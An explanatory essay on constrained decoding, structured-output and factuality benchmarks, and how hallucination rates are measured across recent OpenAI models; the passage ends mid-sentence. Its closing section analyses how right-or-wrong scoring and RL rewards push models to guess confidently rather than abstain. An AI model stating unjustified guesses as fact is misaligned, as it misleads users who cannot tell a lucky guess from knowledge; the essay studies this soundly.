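At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model draws one. Nothing in this process prevents a comma where JSON doesn't allow one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before each draw. The software works out which tokens can still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up what is left. If $h$ is the text so far, $p(t \mid h)$ the model's probability for token $t$, and $V(h)$ the set of allowed tokens, then the software draws each allowed token with probability

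$$q(t \mid h) = \frac{p(t \mid h)}{\sum_{u \in V(h)} p(u \mid h)}$$

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method with a very small schema: an object with one required field, "value", which must hold a number, and no other fields. Suppose that a developer uses this schema to ask how many legs a spider has. With made-up probabilities and simplified tokens, the steps might look like this:

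| Output so far | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `Sure` 60%, `{"` 40% | `{"` 100% |
| `{"` | `legs` 70%, `value` 30% | `value` 100% |
| `{"value":` | `8` 60%, `"` 25%, `6` 15% | `8` 80%, `6` 20% |
| `{"value":8` | `}` 60%, `,` 40% | `}` 100% |

The filter removes the polite opening, the wrong field name, the quotation mark that would have started the word "eight", and the comma that would have introduced another field. The result is `{"value":8}` in about 80% of cases and `{"value":6}` in the rest. Both match the schema, and the filter has no information about spiders with which to exclude the wrong answer.

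The allowed tokens change at every step, so the software needs rules it can check quickly. OpenAI converts each schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested to any depth. According to *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), the open-source tool Outlines instead compiles the schema into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and can't keep count of brackets that nest without limit. OpenAI reported that preparing the grammar added up to 10 seconds to the first request with a typical schema and could take a minute for a complex one, but later requests reused the result.

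Another, less obvious weakness is that the filter checks whether a token can still lead to valid output, but not whether that output is any good. Suppose a customer in Vienna asks for a company's nearest office, and the schema allows only "Germany" or "Australia". Without a filter, the model would answer "Austria" 60% of the time, "Germany" 35% and "Australia" 5%. If the tokenizer splits both "Austria" and "Australia" after "Austr", that token has a probability of 65% and passes the filter, because "Australia" begins with it. At the next step the filter blocks "ia", leaving only "alia". The model therefore sends the customer to Australia 65% of the time, although it originally gave "Germany" seven times the probability of "Australia".

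*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Park and colleagues as evidence that simple grammar filters distort a model's probabilities in this way. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes one fix, which is to base the constrained output on a draft. In the Vienna example, a draft that had already settled on Germany would make "Austr" much less likely.

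### Training compared with a filter

OpenAI's announcement gives separate figures for training and for constrained decoding. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below 40%. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93%. Adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%.

The rise from below 40% to 93% suggests that training can teach a model a good deal about format. But GPT-4o differed from GPT-4 in many other ways, so the schema training may not account for the whole rise. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether that training was SFT or RL, though RL is plausible given the experiment by Lu and colleagues, which used a validator as the reward. The last 7 points came from software around the model, not from RL.

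If each output has a 93% chance of being valid, a program that makes ten independent calls gets ten valid outputs only about 48% of the time. OpenAI wrote that the trained model "still did not meet the reliability that developers need", although Srivastava and Aggarwal cite GPT-4o as an example of exceptional reliability. A model's formatting habits can also change between versions, as GPT-4's did for code in 2023.

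The guarantee has exceptions too. In 2024, OpenAI listed refusals, answers that hit the length limit before the closing bracket, and calls to several tools at once. It also supported only part of the JSON Schema standard, and that limitation persists. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from complex documents, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding but each support only a subset of the standard. With these modes switched on, none of the tested models produced any valid output for company financial filings or résumés. A developer with a large schema may therefore get no answer at all, though this failure is easy to notice.

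### Valid output with wrong values

Early benchmarks of structured output mostly tested its form. JSONSchemaBench (2025) runs about 10,000 real schemas through six constrained-decoding tools and measures how many schemas the tools can handle and how fast, so it compares the tools more than the models. StructEval (2025) tests models on 18 formats and 44 types of task. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, averaged 75.58 on it, a score now mainly of historical interest.

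Singh and colleagues tested values as well as form, with 21 models. Each model received a text, a question and a schema. Most of the texts were Wikipedia passages, and the rest were transcripts of scanned documents and of meetings. The scores below combine all of these, though the Wikipedia passages carry about 93% of the weight:

| Model | Valid and matches schema | Values exactly right | Whole answer exactly right |
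|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9% | 78.3% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 93.9% | 77.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 79.6% | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |

GPT-5.4 produced valid output almost every time but got the whole answer right less than half the time. Invalid output scores zero for its values, but it was so rare that it explains very little of the gap. A typical error is to write "American country music artist" where the source supports only "country music artist", and every schema validator accepts both.

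Newer models in the table didn't consistently do better than older ones either. GPT-5 matched the schema more often than GPT-4.1 but got fewer values right, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three columns. Singh and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, so the comparison may understate what newer models can do. They argue that developers usually run extraction this way. The test also predates GPT-6.

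The scoring is strict. "United States" is marked wrong if the expected value is "American", and a correct list is marked wrong if its order differs. One sample schema requires a sentence of free-text reasoning. Under the published formula, a model that got the other five values right but worded that sentence differently from the expected answer would score 83% for values and zero for the whole answer. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score for values rises from 79.8% to 86.9%, so some of the apparent errors, though probably not most, are differences in wording.

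Results also depend heavily on the source. The best model got 83.0% of values right on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings. The models received all the sources as text, so difficulty processing images or audio can't explain the drop. Singh and colleagues attribute it mainly to the greater length of the transcripts. They work for JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, is in the comparison but ranks only sixth overall.

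### Whether strict formats make answers worse

A filter that guarantees the format might still make the content worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML. The company .txt, which develops Outlines, objected in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the prompts for structured and free-form answers had not been comparable. It reported slightly better results for structured output when they were. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its objection is serious.

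It matters because a language model solves many problems partly by writing out the steps. A schema can leave room for this or take it away:

```
{"answer": ..., "reasoning": ...}
{"reasoning": ..., "answer": ...}
```

When the answer field comes before the reasoning field, a model that hasn't already worked out the problem has to commit to an answer and can then only defend it. Putting the reasoning first lets the model work towards an answer. OpenAI's announcement recommends a separate field for reasoning, and its example puts that field before the answer. Field names may also matter. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats them as a way of giving the model instructions. A badly designed schema can therefore make JSON look harmful when the problem is the order or names of the fields.

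*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes to avoid the problem by leaving the filter off until the model produces a trigger token. The model reasons in ordinary text before that token, and only the final JSON has to follow the schema. Flagship models that reason before they answer work in a similar order, so a strict format probably harms their performance less than it harmed that of the 2024 models.

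Later results are mixed. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), every model tested scored highest with a filter built from the schema, lower with a general JSON filter, and lowest with no filter. The test has only 100 instructions, and an output passes only if it matches the correct JSON exactly. A correct value under the wrong field name would fail, so the whole gain could come from fixing the structure, with no improvement in the accuracy of the values.

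*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* reports that, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, constrained decoding ensured valid output but lowered accuracy on math problems. ExtractBench is more relevant to flagships because it uses the three big providers' own structured-output modes. It found that accuracy can fall even when a mode accepts the schema and returns valid JSON, and concludes that these modes can't yet reliably replace a schema in the prompt when the schema is large or deeply nested.

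ExtractBench's explanation is that the filter enforces the full schema at every token and leaves the model no way to fall back on a simpler answer. This matters for justified answers because a careless schema can force a model to invent something. If a required field takes a number that the document doesn't contain, the filter blocks the word "unknown" and the model has to output some number. OpenAI's sample schema for meeting notes avoids this by allowing an empty value where nobody mentioned a due date.

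*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that such results are specific to the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validator tested. If so, both sides of the dispute can be right about what they measured, and a general figure for how much strict formats reduce performance wouldn't mean much.

### Grammar-constrained tool calls in GPT-5

A chat model uses a tool, such as a database or a program that runs code, by writing a request that other software carries out. These requests used to have to be JSON, which is awkward for code, because JSON gives quotation marks and backslashes a special meaning. The model has to mark each one with an extra backslash:

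```
Code:         print("Total:\n")
Inside JSON:  "print(\"Total:\\n\")"
```

If a model puts Python code in JSON and writes `\n` instead of `\\n` inside a quoted string, the code will have a line break in the middle of that string and won't run. A JSON filter wouldn't catch the error because the JSON is still valid. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) acknowledges that the odds of an error increase over hundreds of lines of code.

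GPT-5 can send plain text to a tool, and the developer can supply a grammar for that text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, the model then produces only strings that the grammar accepts. A grammar for database queries prevents malformed queries, but not well-formed ones with the wrong year. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, GPT-5 scored about the same with plain text as with JSON. Perhaps JSON errors rarely caused its failures there.

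### Layouts that users ask for

Structured Outputs is a feature for developers. Someone who types a request for a three-column table into a chat window normally has to rely on the model to follow it. Many such requests are constraints of the kind that IFEval checks. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 include a similar test, COLLIE, in which a model must write text that meets various constraints. GPT-4.1 scored 65.8%, o3 98.4% and GPT-5 99.0%. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, scored 96.9%, so the gain seems to have come from reasoning before answering rather than from size. Reasoning lets a model draft, count and correct before it answers.

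The gain doesn't carry over to every test. On OpenAI's internal test of difficult instructions, which is based on developers' feedback, o3 scored 47.4%, slightly below GPT-4.1's 49.1%, while GPT-5 reached 64.0%. OpenAI measured all of these scores itself.

GPT-5 also has a verbosity setting with three levels. OpenAI states that an explicit request takes priority over the setting, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at any level, though their length may vary. In OpenAI's sample answers about why the sky is blue, the setting changes the formatting as well as the length. The low level gives one plain paragraph, the medium level adds a bulleted list, and the high level has headings and four lists. A user who wants a longer answer in plain paragraphs would have to ask for both the length and the format.

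### Layouts that the model chooses

Models now play a larger part in choosing the layout of their answers. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT with a feature called Intelligent UI. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT can now combine text, visuals and interactive elements, and can choose the format automatically or keep to plain text. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 to decide how to present each answer. For instance, a plan for a Sunday roast can include a slider for the number of guests that recalculates the shopping list.

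OpenAI built a library of interface components and a compiler that displays them as the model generates its answer. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Smarter And Interactive With An Intelligent UI* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI describes the library as a familiar foundation that lets the model decide how to combine the components. Anthropic had already made a similar change. 9to5Mac reports that Claude decides when to answer with a chart or diagram, and that this feature is on by default.

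A program can check whether the slider works, but not whether two sentences would have served the user better. People or a judge model have to decide that, and their preferences affect the result, including raters' liking for lists and bold type. OpenAI concedes that there is "still work ahead" on the model's design judgement. This part of formatting has no fixed standard for checking a claim that new flagships keep to the proper format.

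A tester could still check whether a model follows explicit format requests by asking for plain text a thousand times and counting the charts. However, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers*, users can switch off a setting called "Layout and visuals" on the web, but OpenAI's help page warns that some visual elements may still appear. Search Engine Journal also notes that the announcement doesn't explain how sources will appear when an answer is a chart or a tool. In a paragraph, a citation can follow the sentence it supports, but a savings calculator has no equally obvious place to show where its assumed interest rate came from.

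## Whether the facts in an answer are right

An answer can meet every constraint and still contain false statements. Developers usually report how often this happens as a hallucination rate, where a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. But they calculate the rate in different ways, and a model can do well by one method and badly by another.

### How to count factual errors

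To score a long answer, a grader splits it into separate factual claims and checks each one. Three figures can come out of this:

- The claim error rate is the share of all claims that are false.
- The answer error rate is the share of answers with at least one major error.
- The number of correct claims per answer shows how much accurate information the reader gets.

Suppose someone asks about visiting a museum, and the answer makes five claims but gets the weekly closing day wrong. The claim error rate is 20%. If the model adds five true remarks about the building's history, the rate falls to 10%, but the closing day is still wrong. This padding doesn't improve the answer error rate, which favours short answers because every extra claim could be wrong. If a model told people only that museums have opening hours, both error rates would be zero. Counting correct claims would show how little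 it says, but the count gives a remark about the architecture as much credit as the closing day.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies all three measures to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 came in two main versions: gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers and succeeded o3, and the faster gpt-5-main, which succeeded GPT-4o. With web browsing on, OpenAI measured the following:

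| Model | Claim error rate | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Compared with GPT-4o, o3 had a marginally lower claim error rate but a slightly higher answer error rate. It also made more correct claims than any other model in the comparison. This is probably because o3 put more claims into each answer, which gave people more correct information but also created more chances for a serious mistake.

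Both error rates are much lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, while the number of correct claims per answer fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. If the grader marked every claim as either true or false, o3 averaged about 1.1 false claims per answer and gpt-5-thinking about 0.3. So the newer model didn't lower its error rates mainly by leaving things out.

It is less clear how much gpt-5-main improved in accuracy, because it also gave 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o. A rough calculation can separate the effects of shorter answers and better accuracy. If every claim has the same independent chance of being a major error, GPT-4o's figures imply a chance of about 2.9% per claim. If its answers had been as short as gpt-5-main's, GPT-4o would have made a major error in about 17.5% of them, compared with 20.6% at their actual length. The figure for gpt-5-main was 11.6%, so shorter answers explain about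 a third of the improvement and better accuracy explains the rest.

### Errors by the grader

The grader in OpenAI's test was a language model with access to the web. When OpenAI asked people to check the same claims independently, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. That seems low for measuring error rates of 5%. OpenAI says its staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the human checkers did. Some of the 25% disagreement is therefore human error, but OpenAI doesn't say how much.

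The grader's mistakes matter because factual errors are rare enough for false alarms to outnumber them. If a grader misses 20% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones, a model with a true error rate of 2% gets a measured rate of 4.5%, and about two thirds of the reported errors are false alarms. A successor with a true rate of 1% still gets a measured rate of 3.8%. As with judges of instruction following, the distortion can also favour the newer model if the grader misses more of its errors.

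### With and without the web

ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many developers use OpenAI's models without it. OpenAI compared the two settings using prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact prompts call for detailed answers about particular things, such as people or places, or about broad concepts, while FActScore prompts call for biographies of notable people. o3 listed the relevant claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with its browsing tool, marking each one true, false or unsure.

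OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. OpenAI had o3 grade its own answers, but if o3 tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, that bias would have favored o3, so it probably didn't inflate GPT-5's lead.

OpenAI also ran SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, without web access. gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, while o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% wrongly. The newer model's lower error rate came almost entirely from leaving about 5% of the questions unanswered. Comparing this 40% with the 4.5% measured with browsing doesn't show how much browsing helps, because the 4.5% is a share of individual claims in replies to ordinary requests, many of them easy, while the 40% is a share of whole answers to questions about specific facts.

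The next models in the series can be compared more closely, though only from secondhand figures. stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, repeats error rates from the news site Mashable: 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with lower rates when browsing was on. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% of the same models' answers contained a major error. Aigazine's figures are probably the ones with browsing on, and both sets probably measure the same thing. If so, web access cut GPT-5.2's errors by nearly half, and GPT-5.1 made fewer errors than GPT-5 without the web but more with it.

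### OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and the smaller o4-mini hallucinated more than its earlier reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, a test of factual questions about people. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* gives part of OpenAI's explanation, which is that the most accurate of the three models also made the most claims, so it produced more correct ones and more false ones. OpenAI added that the cause needed more research.

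A new model can easily give more correct answers than its predecessor and also make more errors. For example, if a model attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 45 right, it makes 15 errors. A successor that attempts all 100 and gets 60 right makes 40 errors. Whether that counts as progress depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

GPT-5 was a large improvement over o3, but OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, differ on how much its accuracy improved. AINews' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work* reports OpenAI's launch claim that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave answers with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with" its predecessors "(or slightly better)".

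Both could be fair descriptions of similar data. On Aigazine's figures, the answer error rate fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a reduction of a third, or three percentage points. The reduction looks larger because the comparison is with GPT-5.1, which had done worse than GPT-5. Compared with GPT-5's 7.3%, it is about a fifth. OpenAI's card also gives results by topic. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking stayed below 1% in business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current news.

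OpenAI next claimed fewer hallucinations for GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model that it made the default in ChatGPT. Peters reports OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. The model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations in which users had flagged factual errors.

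In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged. In August, OpenAI put an updated Sol into ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's report on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), put the updated model's factual error rates roughly 60% below those of GPT-5.5 Instant. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on high-stakes prompts and by roughly 30% on the other prompts.

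OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on user-flagged conversations. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, where a model has little time to check its answer. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* reports that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on flagged conversations, and that GPT-6 Luna, at higher effort, matched GPT-5.6 Sol for about a hundredth of the cost.

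Accuracy then fell when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, answers became about 12% shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On the harder version of the test, the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

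If the claims had stayed equally accurate, shorter answers should have lowered the share of answers with an error. That share apparently rose, so either the claims must have become less reliable or the model cut more of the true ones than the false ones. Luna is the OpenAI model most people use, though not the most capable. The update shows that a developer can give up some accuracy for a more agreeable style within three weeks.

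GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports a marked reduction in hallucinations for GPT-6.2, which replaced GPT-6 in paid ChatGPT plans in November. "Marked" is too vague to be much use, because the earlier claims range from "slightly fewer" to 60% fewer.

### Why the reductions can't be multiplied

It would be easy to string these percentages together. If GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol made 60% fewer than that, and GPT-6 Sol halved the number again, the remaining share would be

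$$0.475 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 \approx 0.095$$

The reported error reductions of 52.5%, 60% and one half can't be combined to show a 90% reduction from GPT-5.3 Instant, because they didn't all come from one test. The 52.5% comes from high-stakes prompts and the halving from user-flagged conversations. If one test had produced all three, the calculation would be valid because the error rates of the models in between would cancel. The 60% figure compares GPT-5.5 Instant with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI kept the July version in use elsewhere under the same name. OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June.

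In the same August report, OpenAI warns that readers shouldn't generally compare scores with those in earlier system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The warning appears in a passage on tests for disallowed content, but the reasons apply just as well to factual accuracy. OpenAI also notes in its cards that the scores for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions at launch.

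GPT-5 shows how far the yardstick can move. OpenAI's card of August 2025 and Aigazine's reading of the GPT-5.2 results from December give these figures for what is nominally the same model:

| GPT-5 Thinking | Claim error rate | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |

Between August and December, the share of GPT-5's claims that were false fell to a quarter of its earlier value, while the share of answers with a major error rose by half, from 4.8% to 7.3%. An update to the model is unlikely to explain both changes. In August, an average answer had about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 were false, so most of the false claims must have been minor. If answers in December also had 7.5 claims, only 0.08 of them would have been false, and nearly all of those would have had to be major errors for 7.3% of answers to contain one. Either the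 answers in December contained far more claims, or the grader drew the line between true, false and major differently. Chaining percentage changes from one model to the next through GPT-5 would treat this difference as if it were a change in accuracy.

How much GPT-5.6 Sol improved on its predecessor depends on which predecessor OpenAI compares it with. The July version was slightly better than GPT-5.5, and the August version was about 60% better than GPT-5.5 Instant. The August gain may be larger partly because of the update between July and August, and partly because GPT-5.5 Instant was easier to beat.

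### Tests made from earlier models' mistakes

Several of these results come from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI removes identifying details and has newer models answer. Its cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe measuring both whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The test is useful because it draws on questions people actually asked and mistakes that bothered them enough to complain. But it is biased against any model in the comparison that made the original mistakes.

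Two hypothetical models, Old and New, each get 10% of questions wrong. Each model fails 55% of the time on a tenth of all questions, its weak spots, and 5% of the time on the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, Old gets 100 wrong, 55 in its weak spots and 45 elsewhere by chance. Users flag all 100 errors, and those questions become the test.

If Old answers the 100 questions again, it fails 55% of the time on the first 55 and 5% of the time on the other 45, which comes to 32.5%. New's result depends on how many weak spots the two models share:

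| Overlap between weak spots | Old's error rate | New's error rate | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 32.5% | 10.0% | 69% |
| Half | 32.5% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Complete | 32.5% | 32.5% | None |

New is no more accurate than Old, but when the two share half of their weak spots, New appears to make 38% fewer errors. If users had flagged New's mistakes instead, Old would have appeared more accurate by the same margin. The 38% is close to the 37.3% reduction that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Instant on flagged conversations. This is a coincidence, since the example's numbers are made up, but the example shows that a reduction of this size on such a test needn't reflect any improvement.

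The bias can also build up over several releases. Suppose a developer collects new complaints after every release and tests each model on the errors of the one before it. If each model shares half of its weak spots with the previous one, three releases in a row with no improvement would each appear to cut errors by 38%, and together they would appear to cut errors by 77%.

Counting how often a model repeats the flagged error makes the bias worse. The older model tends to make the exact mistake that the user reported, while the newer model may well get the same question wrong in another way, which this measure ignores. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 overall but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. The bias would produce this pattern if some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.5. The same pattern would appear if OpenAI had used such complaints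 to fix particular mistakes, which would be a real but narrow improvement.

The strength of the bias in OpenAI's tests depends on which models the complaints were about, and OpenAI says only that they came from users of its prior models. If all the complaints were about models older than both models being compared, neither would be tested on its own mistakes. The older of the two might still be at some disadvantage, since it probably shares more weaknesses with the models before it.

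One reply to this criticism in OpenAI's cards is a repeated warning that error rates are much higher on flagged conversations than in everyday use. This keeps readers from misreading the absolute rates, but it doesn't help them compare two models.

The results for August 2026 provide a better reply. Alongside the flagged conversations, OpenAI used one set of prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts and another of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. If the selection of flagged errors had produced most of the apparent gain, the gain should have been larger on flagged conversations than on the other two sets. But GPT-5.6 Sol's reduction was roughly 60% on all three sets, and Luna's was roughly 30% on both the flagged and the fact-heavy prompts. GPT-5.5 Instant had also gained less on flagged conversations than on high-stakes ones. So the bias probably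 isn't the main source of these improvements. The same check isn't possible for GPT-6 Astra, because the hallucinations section of its card reports only the test with flagged conversations.

OpenAI has also developed a method that avoids selecting for errors. It sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data, removed the last answer, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a replacement. It tested GPT-5.5 on the same conversations under the same conditions. OpenAI used the results to predict how often a model would mislead users in practice, including by fabricating facts. It describes the rate of fabrication as very low, but adds that the judge model is known to be less precise for this category. The judge checks the model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, so it would presumably miss an honest mistake. Sending the replacement answers to a fact-checking grader would come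 closer to measuring what users want to know.

An easier remedy would be to collect equal numbers of flagged errors from both models and test both on the combined set. In the example where the models share half their weak spots, Old and New would each score about 26%, which would remove the false difference between them.

### Tests that other organisations run

OpenAI's factuality figures compare its models only with one another, so they can't show whether ChatGPT is more accurate than Claude or Gemini. Two well-known outside tests allow that comparison, each using a fixed set of short factual questions that a model answers from memory. SimpleQA Verified, from Google DeepMind, is a smaller, corrected version of OpenAI's SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, covers subjects such as law, health and software. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts declining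 to answer as zero.

The scoring rule makes a great difference, as the SimpleQA results in OpenAI's GPT-5 card show. The last column applies the right-minus-wrong rule to them:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 8 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | −51 |

The share of right answers is slightly higher for o4-mini than for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini does far worse when wrong answers are penalized, because it guessed at nearly every question that gpt-5-thinking-mini didn't answer.

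The term "hallucination rate" is no clearer here than it is for long answers. OpenAI's 40% for gpt-5-thinking is the share of all questions that it got wrong. The share of attempted questions it got wrong is 42%. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the answers that weren't right, including those where the model declined, which would give 89%. All three percentages describe the same set of answers, so rates from different organisations can't be compared without checking the denominators.

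Other tests give the model a document and check whether its answer sticks to the text. Vectara, a company that sells search software, asks models to summarise texts and uses a classifier to look for statements that the text doesn't support. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite combines a task of this kind with questions to be answered from memory, questions that need a web search, and questions about images. A model can do well on Vectara's test and badly on AA-Omniscience, since copying faithfully from a page requires no knowledge of the subject. A summary can also be faithful to a document that is wrong.

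In the structured-output test by Singh and colleagues, each model also received a text containing the right values and still got some of them wrong. Giving a model the right source therefore removes one cause of factual errors but leaves others, such as picking the wrong figure or adding a detail the source doesn't contain.

Some newer tests check accuracy as part of a larger task. On the legal assignments of Harvey LAB-AA, a single material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score on the main measure to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In AA-AnalystAgent, from Artificial Analysis, a model has to find or calculate figures, such as California's Medicaid spending on medical transport, from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts,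 so someone who asked one of the other questions only once might have received a wrong figure.

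## Knowing when not to answer

Suppose someone asks a chat model for an obscure scientist's birthday, and the model has no information about it. If it names a date anyway, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A test of factual accuracy would count a lucky guess as correct, but the answer wouldn't be justified, because the model stated the date as fact without evidence. The user couldn't tell from the answer whether the date was right.

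Models often fail to say "I don't know" when that is the justified answer, even if the user has asked them to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why guessing pays

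Kalai and two of his three co-authors work at OpenAI. Their explanation starts with pre-training. To write only true statements, a model needs some way of telling them from false ones, and for some facts the training text contains no pattern that would help. Spelling follows rules, but birthdays don't. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine using the language model as a classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's own error rate then satisfies

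$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of statements that the classifier gets wrong when half are valid and half false, $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that pre-training tends to keep small. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so the second term is tiny. A model that can't sort true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

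Later training could replace these errors with "I don't know". The next premise is that the usual tests discourage that answer. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gives only partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while abstaining scores zero. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

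The final premise, that developers optimise their models for such scores, is the least well supported. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the work he co-wrote as "entirely theoretical". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". On this account, the scores lead developers to make choices that favour guessing.

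But RL can encourage guessing more directly, because RLVR often uses the same right-or-wrong rule as its reward. Suppose a model trained with GRPO produces 64 answers to one question. It declines to answer in 60 of them and guesses in four, and one guess is right. That guess gets an advantage of about +7.9, while the 60 refusals get about −0.13 each, the same as the three wrong guesses. The update makes the lucky answer more likely and abstention less likely, and the model may keep guessing on other questions, where the memorised answer doesn't help.

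The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays on average only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > t$$

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points:

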